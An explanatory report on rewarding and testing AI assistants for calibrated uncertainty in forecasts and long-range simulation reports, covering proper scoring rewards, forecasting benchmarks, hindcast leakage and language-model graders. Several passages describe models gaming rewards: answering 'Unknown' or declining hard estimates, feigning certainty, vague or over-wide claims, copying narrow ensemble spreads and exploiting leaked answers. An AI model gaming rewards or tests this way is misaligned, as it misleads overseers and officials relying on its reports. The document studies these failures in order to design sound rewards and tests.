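Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95 per cent sure then earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average by answering, while one that is 80 per cent sure loses 1 point on average. A model therefore scores best by saying "I don't know" when its confidence is below the threshold. But a hospital manager may need to know whether the chance of a shortage is 5 or 40 per cent, and a model that only answers or abstains cannot report that.

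### A reward for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give a confidence with each answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared error is called the Brier score. Like the interval score, it is proper, so a model gets the best average result by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right.

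| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A model that honestly states its probability p of being right receives an average reward of p², which is 0.64 for an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right. Because this average rises with p, the reward also encourages accuracy.

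Squaring the difference between confidence and correctness is essential when penalising errors. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the plain difference instead. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, that penalty would average 0.42 for a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a confidence of 1.0, so the model would learn to claim certainty.

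The reward also needs the correctness term. Without it, an answer given with an honest 70 per cent confidence scores −0.21 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores a perfect 0, because that answer is certain to be wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*).

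A reward that includes a correctness term can still give too much weight to the squared error. If the squared error counts double, giving up gives the model more reward than trying whenever its chance of being right is below 50 per cent. Under that reward, the small model's accuracy fell from 21 to 10 per cent on the hardest questions in one dataset, and from 63 to 53 per cent on the easiest. With the weights that Damani and colleagues used, accuracy stayed close to the original level on both. An AI science assistant trained on a badly balanced reward might decline to estimate anything difficult, and a reader could easily mistake this for modesty.

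Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to make some hard to answer. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. They also tested the model on six sets of questions it had not trained on.

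| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the familiar task with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks it halved the error to an average of 21 percentage points, which is still large. Reporting on a population projection is very different from anything in HotpotQA, so the results on unfamiliar tasks better indicate what an assistant would do. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

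Instructions improved calibration much less than the reward did. When the researchers told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

Even a proper reward can produce a poorly calibrated model if the training algorithm distorts it. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares the rewards of several responses to the same question and divides the differences by their standard deviation. In an experiment on artificial data, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.239 with that division and 0.002 without it. Accuracy was the same in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

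RLCR rewards a model for accurately estimating the chance that its answer is right, rather than the uncertainty of the future. It would therefore teach an assistant to express near-certainty about any range it had copied correctly from an output file. For simulations, the reward needs to depend on what the report leads a reader to believe about the winter.

### Rewarding what a reader can infer

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train a model to state its uncertainty. They had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on each topic. Another language model combined the paragraphs on each topic into a summary, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. Training on these summaries taught Llama to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of".

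They then used reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was essentially the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the right answer. It was −0.51 if the reader gave that answer 60 per cent, and −3.0 if the reader gave it 5 per cent. Llama therefore scored better by mentioning a plausible alternative when its favourite answer was doubtful.

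Human readers made better-calibrated predictions from these paragraphs than from paragraphs by a model trained only to be factual, and their predictions were at least as accurate. The improvement in calibration carried over to science questions and biographies, although Band and colleagues tested those with simulated readers. The researchers told all readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, but a real official would not ignore it.

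Such models can score well on tests by writing evasively. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time could attach "60 per cent" to every claim and have no calibration error, but readers could not tell which claims to doubt. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that their model used a wide range of confidence levels. But they found that models trained to express confidence made vaguer claims in biographies, which raised their measured accuracy. An assistant could likewise raise its measured accuracy by writing only that admissions "will change over the winter".

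A later method, *LoVeC* (2025), trains a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence of a long text. The scores show readers which sentences to check, but a report can leave out the condition that matters most even if every sentence in it is correct.

A developer could adapt the simulated reader to simulation reports by asking it what the runs show. In the invented region, the reader might estimate the share of runs with more than 600 admissions if a variant arrives and protection lasts. The output file gives the answer, 76 per cent, so the developer could reward the assistant without waiting for winter. For other questions, such as how likely the variant is to arrive, the right answer should be "the simulation cannot tell". A report would lose points if it left the reader with a precise figure for one of these.

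This is only a proposal. It would train an assistant to report a simulation faithfully, so an assistant that faithfully reported a bad simulation would still get the highest score.

### Training on real questions after they resolve

To reward a language model's statements about the world, developers need outcomes to compare them with. They can ask the model to forecast events that happened after its training data end, and score the forecasts immediately because the outcomes are already known.

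*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this method to train a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions, with the negative Brier score as the reward. The reward needs no correctness term because the model states the probability of an event and has no separate answer to get wrong on purpose. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a model of this size trained on proper scores matched larger frontier models in accuracy and was better calibrated.

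Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with short answers, such as the name of a country's next prime minister. More than 40 per cent of the questions they first selected contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for leaked answers.

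Chandak and colleagues also found a weakness in the RLCR reward. An answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right, given with 10 per cent confidence, earns only 0.1² = 0.01 on average, hardly more than "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained on that reward answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time. They added another point for a correct answer, which raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" responses fell to about 4 per cent. Their final model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025.

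In 2026 researchers extended the method in several directions:

- *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on questions as they resolve, so neither the model nor its search tool can know the answer in advance. Forecasts improved over eight days of training.
- *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses a logarithmic reward, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score. It restricts probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, because the penalty for an event given zero probability would be infinite.
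- *AlphaBet* (2026) covers agents that update a forecast on several dates. It proves that honest probabilities earn the most under an exact proper score, but points out that the guarantee does not strictly hold if the developer limits the logarithmic penalty.

Simulation reports mostly contain quantities, but Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numerical answers. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) is closer to the simulation case. It trained a language model to predict how fast a program would run, using eight ordered categories of speed. One of its rewards was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalises near misses less than large errors. The ordinary Brier score ignores the order of the categories. If hospital admissions turn out to be 1,100, a forecast of 1,000 should earn a higher reward than one of 5,000, so CRPS or the weighted interval score (WIS) would be a better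 choice than the Brier score.

Training on short horizons may also improve longer forecasts. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) tuned a weather model on forecasts one and then two days ahead, and its longer forecasts improved too. But the same physics governs the weather on day two and day ten, whereas a multi-year projection has to allow for variants and policies that may not appear in any short training period.

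Chandak and colleagues tested their model on events up to 2028 by checking whether its probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, an event cannot be more likely to happen by 2027 than by 2028. Training improved one set of consistency measures by 44 per cent and another by 19 per cent. Consistency checks can find mistakes before outcomes are known, but a model that gives 10 per cent for 2027 and 20 per cent for 2028 is consistent even if the true chances are 60 and 80 per cent. The researchers left out long written forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them.

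### Substitutes for an outcome in 2060

None of these studies trained a model to write reports on long-range simulations. A developer who wanted to do that would need a substitute for the missing outcomes. Researchers have tested parts of at least four candidates on other tasks, but using them for simulation reports is a proposal.

A developer could generate thousands of artificial epidemics or populations with hidden mechanisms. The assistant would see the early data from each and write a report, and software would score the report's ranges against what happened 50 simulated years later. The developer could generate as many outcomes as needed and would know every true probability. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* shows that knowing the true probabilities is valuable for finding faults in a training method, and Influpaint learned partly from simulated influenza seasons, but neither involved written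 reports.

A model could learn patterns in how the developer built the training examples instead of how to reason about uncertainty. If immunity fades in 30 per cent of the invented epidemics, answering "30 per cent" every time the data are unclear will score well. The assistant might then tell an official that immunity to a real disease has a 30 per cent chance of fading, when that number came from a setting in the developer's code. Varying the percentage between batches would help, although the model could still learn the average. The developer should also keep some mechanisms out of training and use them to test whether the assistant's ranges are wide enough for mechanisms it was not trained on.

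Developers would also have to decide what the assistant should say when the data cannot answer the question. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should report "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with almost no confidence. Under deep uncertainty, the first is usually better if the assistant also explains what information is missing and which decisions depend on it.

An assistant could be trained on hindcasts, for example by giving it population data up to 1980 and rewarding it for its projection of 2020. Real history contains surprises that a developer might not think to invent, such as the baby boom. But few independent histories exist, and the language model has probably read about most of them. A model that remembers the outcome can put a narrow range around it and earn a high reward. It would then learn to give narrow ranges for 2060 too, even though it has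 no outcome to remember. Hiding names and dates, as Mao and colleagues did for France, makes recall harder but does not rule it out.

If the reward depends only on coverage, a model can also exploit it by giving very wide ranges, since "between 0 and 100,000 admissions a week" will always contain the true number. The interval score and the WIS prevent this by penalising wide intervals, and *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) scores AI forecasts with a WIS built from 50, 80 and 90 per cent intervals. As the logarithmic scoring in ERA's search showed, a developer would still have to choose the scale carefully, or the largest countries would dominate the reward.

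Training could instead reward the assistant when its stated uncertainty matches the spread of predictions from an ensemble of models. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests using ensemble disagreement when the right answers are unavailable, but does not test the idea.

Experiments with human forecasters offer some support for rewards calculated without knowing the outcome. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) estimated the accuracy of more than 1,000 participants in a forecasting competition without using the outcomes, and the estimates were close to the participants' true Brier scores. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an experiment on reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for agreeing with another group's forecast. People rewarded this way made slightly less accurate forecasts than people scored on outcomes, but the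 difference was not significant.

These methods work best when forecasters make different mistakes. If every model in an ensemble leaves out fading immunity, an assistant will get a higher reward by leaving it out too. Even the US Scenario Modeling Hub's 95 per cent intervals contained only about 80 per cent of outcomes, so an assistant that learned to copy them perfectly would be just as overconfident. An assistant that builds the ensemble itself can raise its reward even more easily by writing several near-copies of one model and matching their narrow spread. The developer should at least use models that other teams built.

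Human experts could grade reports and reward those that explain the uncertainty well, including in ways no formula captures, such as admitting that nobody knows how people will behave. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so ordinary ratings could train an assistant to remove its caveats.

If the developer tells raters to reward caveats, the assistant may learn stock disclaimers, such as "All models are simplifications, and actual results may vary." That sentence is true of every simulation, so the official learns nothing from it about this one. It could do harm if readers learn to skip the paragraph that contains it. Raters could give no credit for a caveat that would fit equally well in a report on a different model.

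Software could make the test stricter. It could take each assumption named in a caveat, change it by an amount fixed in advance, rerun the simulation and give a point only if the result changes the official's decision. To discourage an assistant from listing everything it can think of, the software could deduct a fifth of a point for every other caveat. A report with three relevant caveats would earn 3 points, and adding 20 irrelevant ones would reduce that to −1. But the software could not check a mechanism that the simulation leaves out unless somebody first added it, so experts would still have to judge the most important omissions.

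### Learning from late outcomes without retraining

*EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) learns from its mistakes without changing its language model's weights, which were fixed after training on COVID-19 data up to May 2021. For each of the next 81 weekly rounds, it predicted whether hospital admissions in each US state would fall substantially, fall moderately, stay stable, rise moderately or rise substantially.

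When the outcomes arrived, EpiEvolve wrote and stored a one-sentence explanation of each result. It turned recurring patterns into rules, which it added to later prompts along with eight relevant past cases. One rule predicted a moderate increase if a new variant was emerging, admissions had been stable for at least two of the past five weeks and less than 75 per cent of people had been vaccinated. The rule had been right in 10 of 14 cases (71 per cent). In June 2022 it helped EpiEvolve correctly predict an increase in Florida, while the model without the stored material predicted no change. That brought the rule's record to 11 of 15 cases (73 per cent).

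EpiEvolve was right 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for the same model without memory and 56.6 per cent for a version the researchers kept retraining. After a new variant took over, EpiEvolve took two weeks on average to return to its usual accuracy for the new period, while the other two took five.

This is a hindcast, and the underlying language model dates from 2025, so its training data may have included information about these waves. The version without memory had the same advantage, which makes the comparison fairer. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, so the result doesn't show that EpiEvolve can reliably estimate the uncertainty of its forecasts.

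Its rules are still attractive for an assistant because an official can read them and see how many cases support each one. But that count can overstate the evidence, since several states may have followed the same national wave.

EpiEvolve received its outcomes every week, but the outcome of a projection to 2100 is decades away. An assistant could store the projection's assumptions, check those that early data can test, such as the UN's fertility intervals, and add the results to its next report. Nobody has tested such a system on long-range reports, and early birth counts could not show whether fertility will recover in the 2060s.

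## Testing an assistant's long-range reports

One way to test a report on a simulation is to compare each statement with the simulator's output. *SimulRAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this for long answers to questions about climate and epidemics. The method catches many errors, but it can't detect errors in the simulator itself.

### Checking a report claim by claim

Xu and colleagues used two emulators, which are fast approximations of larger simulators. One predicts local temperatures under different emissions, and the other predicts influenza seasons in US states. For each emulator, a language model wrote 200 questions with reference answers based on the emulator's output. SimulRAG then answers a question in six steps:

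1. A language model reads the question and the simulator's handbook and chooses the inputs. Software runs the simulator and puts the output into sentences.
2. The language model also writes several answers without the output, splits each into short claims and merges the duplicates.
3. Software gives each claim a confidence score, which is higher if more of the answers support it.
4. Another model judges whether the simulator could check the claim at all.
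5. If a claim has low confidence and the simulator can check it, a model compares it with the output and corrects it if necessary.
6. The language model writes a final answer from the claims that now have enough confidence.

With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SimulRAG's answers contained 30.4 per cent more true claims than answers from the best simpler method of giving a model the same output, and the proportion of claims that were true was 16.3 per cent higher. Checking 45 per cent of the claims worked about as well as checking all of them.

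Here, a claim about the simulation counts as "true" if it agrees with the simulator. The instructions for correcting claims tell the model to assume the simulator's output is "100% correct and accurate". In the invented region, one simulator gives a peak of about 700 admissions if a variant arrives, because it assumes protection lasts. Suppose an assistant wrote that the peak could reach 1,400 if protection faded. A check against that simulator alone could change the figure to 700 and count the change as an improvement.

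The reference answers also leave out uncertainty. One gives a median peak of about 2,234 people in hospital for an influenza season in four states, with no range, although the emulator includes random variation. The question specified a reproduction number of 2.2 and 10 per cent prior immunity, but the claims extracted from the answer mention neither, which turns a scenario projection into a forecast. One claim is only that the season "is forecasted to be severe and rapidly escalating".

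A claim check is still worth running first, because an assistant that copies numbers wrongly has failed already. A fuller battery would add five tests:

- **Invented worlds:** the assistant gets an incomplete model of an artificial epidemic or population, and software measures the coverage of its ranges at each horizon.
- **Hindcasts:** the assistant projects a past period from the data as first published.
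- **A changed assumption:** the developer changes one assumption and checks whether the stated range moves as it should.
- **Shortening:** somebody else shortens the report, and the developer counts which caveats survive.
- **A decision:** readers use the report to choose between plans.

### Invented worlds

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. Each model reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predicts quantities such as the number of cities, at seven horizons from 30 to 210 turns ahead. The researchers can then run the game forward and score the predictions immediately. They also ask the models about facts stated in the report. The nine models in the main comparison made almost no mistakes on these questions, so misreading explains little of the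 error in their predictions.

The models' average error on quantities was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30. In an analysis of the civilisations' treasuries that Lee and colleagues also cite, about half of the outcomes at the two longest horizons fell below the forecast 10th percentile, when only 10 per cent should have. Averaging coverage over all the horizons would have made this failure look much milder.

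Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used artificial epidemics, which are closer to an assistant's work. They gave 27 language models the first 60 steps of an epidemic as unlabelled numbers and asked for forecast ranges up to 210 steps ahead. Cases grew exponentially, then fell after an intervention. More capable models tended to give worse ranges. The rank correlation between general ability and range quality was −0.62, on a scale from −1 (more capable models always did worse) to 1 (they always did better). When growth before the fall was linear, the correlation was +0.61.

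The more capable models apparently detected exponential growth and raised the top of their ranges to follow it, but did not lower the bottom to allow for a reversal. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,339 real measles seasons from US states between 1928 and 1962. More capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 16 weeks ahead (−0.42), so a test that stopped at two weeks would have picked the wrong models for a seasonal projection.

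The choice of score matters as much as the horizon. In the Freeciv games, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse on ranges at the longest horizon (−0.42). Forecasts of 700 and 70,000 admissions get the same score on a question such as "Will admissions exceed 600?"

Newer models may do better, because the newest model in this study was Claude Opus 4.6 and the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum for the epidemics. But more reasoning may not be enough, because the pattern in the games was stronger among models that did reason (−0.56).

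These models extrapolated from numbers alone, whereas an AI science assistant would have a simulator. A developer could give the assistant an SEIR model with permanent immunity and early data from an artificial epidemic in which immunity fades after a year. Even a careless assistant should have good coverage at four weeks, but to have good coverage at 52 weeks, an assistant would need to notice that the model might be missing something and widen its range. The developer should score the width of the range as well as its coverage.

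The developer also needs enough worlds to measure calibration reliably. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) consists of three invented text worlds in which every probability is known exactly, and its experiments show how the number of cases affects estimates of calibration. A developer could use such worlds to find out how many epidemics a full test needs before running it. Good results would still not show that the assistant's advice is right for a real country. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, warns explicitly that performance on it does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

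### Changing one assumption

Researchers can also use a saved game to test "what if" questions properly. Lee and colleagues loaded a game at turn 60, switched one civilisation to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold, and played on. They told the models about the change and asked for new forecasts. For all nine models, the new forecasts were on average closer to what happened in the changed game than the original forecasts were.

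Claude Opus 4.5 still predicted the republic's future badly. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.169 for the unchanged game and 0.360 for the changed one. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25. With a dummy condition that changed nothing, the model scored 0.165, so the word "if" alone does not explain the worse score.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This weakness matters for scenario projections because each one is an answer to a conditional question. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement.

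For a report on a simulation, the developer can find the right answer by rerunning the simulator. In the invented region, if protection lasts, adding a variant should move the range for the peak week from 200–450 to 450–1,050. Learning that an estimate of immunity came from 200 blood samples instead of 2,000 should widen the assistant's range but leave it in roughly the same place. An official's remark that she hopes for a quiet winter should have no effect on the range.

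### Hindcasts and a model's memory

A fair hindcast is hard to arrange because the assistant must not have access to later corrections to the data, which had made Google's ERA look better than it was. Bracher and Funk note that archives of data as first published already exist and that tools for freezing such data for scoring are starting to appear.

Even when a language model is given the right data for a test, its training data may have included what happened next. Suppose a developer gives an assistant US data up to 1 November 2021 and asks for a projection of the winter. If the model was trained after 2021, its training data may include thousands of articles about the Omicron wave, while human modellers in early November 2021 had never heard of Omicron. The assistant could warn of a highly transmissible variant and give a range that contains the January peak, and the developer would mistake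 this for good judgement.

Even a faint memory can raise a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the effect with a simple formula:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is how strongly the memory pulls the forecast, from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened. Suppose an honest forecaster would have given a record winter wave a 5 per cent chance, and the wave happened. The Brier score for that forecast is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 52.5 per cent and the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.23. Memory improves the score most for outcomes that surprised people at the time, which are the ones a long-range test most needs to include.

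Zhang and Stadie confirmed that planted memories have this kind of effect. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy that saw the outcomes improved its Brier score by about 0.01 on questions whose outcome appeared in one document, and by 0.063 on questions whose outcome appeared in 64.

The usual check for leakage is to see whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because their general knowledge was less out of date for those questions.

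A better method is to look for a sudden loss of accuracy exactly at the cutoff, since general knowledge should go out of date gradually. Zhang and Stadie found a sudden loss of 0.078 on the Brier scale for GPT-5.5. They found no significant leakage in several other models, but their tests could have missed smaller amounts.

Information about the future can also reach an assistant from outside the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the search engine ranks old pages using what people have found important since. The researchers also found that at least 10 per cent of the questions in one test set were trivial for anyone who knew that the answer had to be settled by a certain date.

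Testers often can't tell whether a model is remembering an outcome or using legitimate knowledge. When Merrill and colleagues showed models COVID-19 case numbers without labels, more capable models gave worse ranges than less capable ones (−0.49), but they gave better ranges when the country and starting date were named (+0.39). The models may have remembered the waves, or they may have used what they knew about how such epidemics behave. Naming the country did not help with episodes of hyperinflation, even though models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly, so a model can evidently know about an event without using that knowledge in its forecast.

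There are several remedies, and none works fully for long-range projections:

- **Asking about the real future.** Epoch AI points out that this removes the risk of contamination in ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores models on events that have not happened yet. A projection for 2060 would take decades to score.
- **Testing only on events after the cutoff.** Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months, because stated cutoffs are unreliable. For a recent model, this leaves a year or two of history at most.
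- **Comparing with a model that has an earlier cutoff.** The two models need similar abilities. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, it made another model appear to have leakage that a better-matched comparison did not support. Any model trained before Omicron would have the same problem.
- **Hiding names and dates**, as Mao and colleagues did for France. A model may still recognise the shape of a famous epidemic.

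A developer can still learn from a contaminated hindcast if the assistant does badly, but a good result is much harder to interpret because the assistant may have remembered the outcome. If its range missed the peak of the Omicron wave even though it might have remembered that wave, the developer has little reason to trust its ranges for a winter it cannot remember.

### What forecasting benchmarks show

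In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, on questions about the real future, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

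These results are more convincing than earlier claims of parity based on hindcasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting those claims, partly because many of the papers behind them report leakage problems.

But the evidence for parity mostly concerns the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in pointing this out, but any young benchmark has this problem. ForecastBench also scored probabilities of events rather than ranges, though the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026. More capable models can be better at estimating probabilities but worse at giving ranges, so an assistant's current leaderboard rank is weak evidence about its long-range intervals.

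### Twenty projections, one shock

Suppose an assistant projects next winter's peak admissions for 20 regions, and 19 of the 20 outcomes fall inside its 95 per cent intervals. If the regions were independent, this would be good evidence that the intervals' true coverage is close to 95 per cent. An assistant with that coverage has a 74 per cent chance of getting at least 19 outcomes inside its intervals, compared with 7 per cent for an assistant whose true coverage is 80 per cent.

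Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new variant arrives and affects every region. A careful assistant allows for this, so its intervals contain 95 per cent of outcomes whether or not the variant arrives. The intervals of a careless assistant, which ignores the variant, contain 95 per cent of outcomes in a winter without it and none in a winter with it, so their long-run coverage is 0.7 × 95 = 66.5 per cent.

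| Result | Careful assistant | Careless assistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One projection, one hit | 95% | 66.5% | 1.43 |
| Twenty projections, at least 19 hits | 74% | 52% | 1.43 |

The ratio measures how strongly each result favours the careful assistant, and it is the same in both rows. In this example, 19 hits in 20 are no better evidence than one hit in one, because almost all the information comes from whether the variant arrived. The developer would need equally good results from nine separate winters to reach a ratio of 20.

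The careless assistant may even look better, because its narrower intervals would usually earn a better weighted interval score in the 70 per cent of winters without a variant. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem in forecasting contests, where the winner often bet everything on one event that affected many questions. They recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own starting date, but note that an event like COVID-19 can affect almost every question in a period.

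Shocks of this kind are common. Howerton and colleagues found that unexpected variants invalidated the assumptions in half of the Scenario Modeling Hub's published rounds. A developer who uses invented worlds can include as many shocks as the test needs, and a single winter with a variant would expose the careless assistant. The worlds should also include winters without shocks, or the assistant could pass by predicting a disaster every time.

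### Shortened reports and real decisions

A good report can still mislead if a colleague cuts it to two sentences. Earlier studies found that AI summaries often omit the limits on a result, and a developer can use the same approach to test the original report. Experts would first list the caveats that could change the decision. For the layered report on winter admissions, these would include the condition about the variant and the warning that model ranges are often too narrow. Several people and language models would then shorten the report to 100 words, 50 words and one sentence, and the developer would record which caveats each version kept.

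The test could also compare wordings. The condition is harder to drop from "Admissions would peak at about 1,400 if a variant arrived and protection faded" than from "Admissions will peak at about 1,400. This assumes a variant and fading protection." If the condition is kept more often with the first wording, the assistant should write that way by default.

The most direct test of a report is whether its readers make good decisions. The developer could run this test as the road-salting and power-line experiments did, by giving people costs and scoring their choices. For the invented region, the developer could generate a set of winters, 30 per cent of which have both a variant and fading protection. Compared with adding no places, preparing extra places would save £4 million in those winters and cost £1 million in the rest. The average saving is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = £0.5 million. If half of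 the report's readers still chose to add no places, the average loss across all readers would be £0.25 million. The developer could compare this with the loss when readers are given a single number or the full table of results instead.

Language models could stand in for the readers in early rounds, as they did when Band and colleagues trained a model to state its uncertainty. But busy officials may skip sentences that a language model would process, so the final rounds should use people who make such decisions, with a realistic time limit.

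### Grading by another language model

Software can score how much a report covers and whether it copied numbers correctly, but somebody has to judge whether a caveat is clear or an omission is important. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model as the grader.

Evidence is mixed on how well language-model graders agree with people. The model that Belem and colleagues used as a judge matched human readers well, but only on the narrow question of whether a rewritten text sounded more certain. The language model that graded EpidemIQs' papers gave higher marks on average than the human experts, but the averages do not show whether it marked down the same papers as they did.

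In SimulRAG, a language model graded the claims about the simulator and PhD students graded the rest, so the results do not show how often the model and the students would have agreed. A language model also wrote the reference answers, so a grader comparing an answer with them would have no reason to notice a missing range.

A grader can also agree with experts on most reports without catching any faulty ones. Suppose experts find that 90 of 100 reports state the condition behind the main number. A grader that always answers "yes" agrees with them 90 per cent of the time but misses all 10 faulty reports. Developers should therefore publish the share of faulty reports that the grader catches and the share of good ones it wrongly rejects.

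They can measure both by planting faults, much as Zhang and Stadie planted memories. Software could take reports that experts have approved and halve the width of a range, delete a condition or change "would" to "will". The grader should lower its mark each time, and it should not raise the mark if the software adds a stock disclaimer. The hardest fault to plant is the omission of a mechanism that nobody thought of, and a grader trained on much the same literature as the assistant is likely to miss it too. Experts should therefore read at least a sample of the reports and list what they think is missing before they see the grader's marks.
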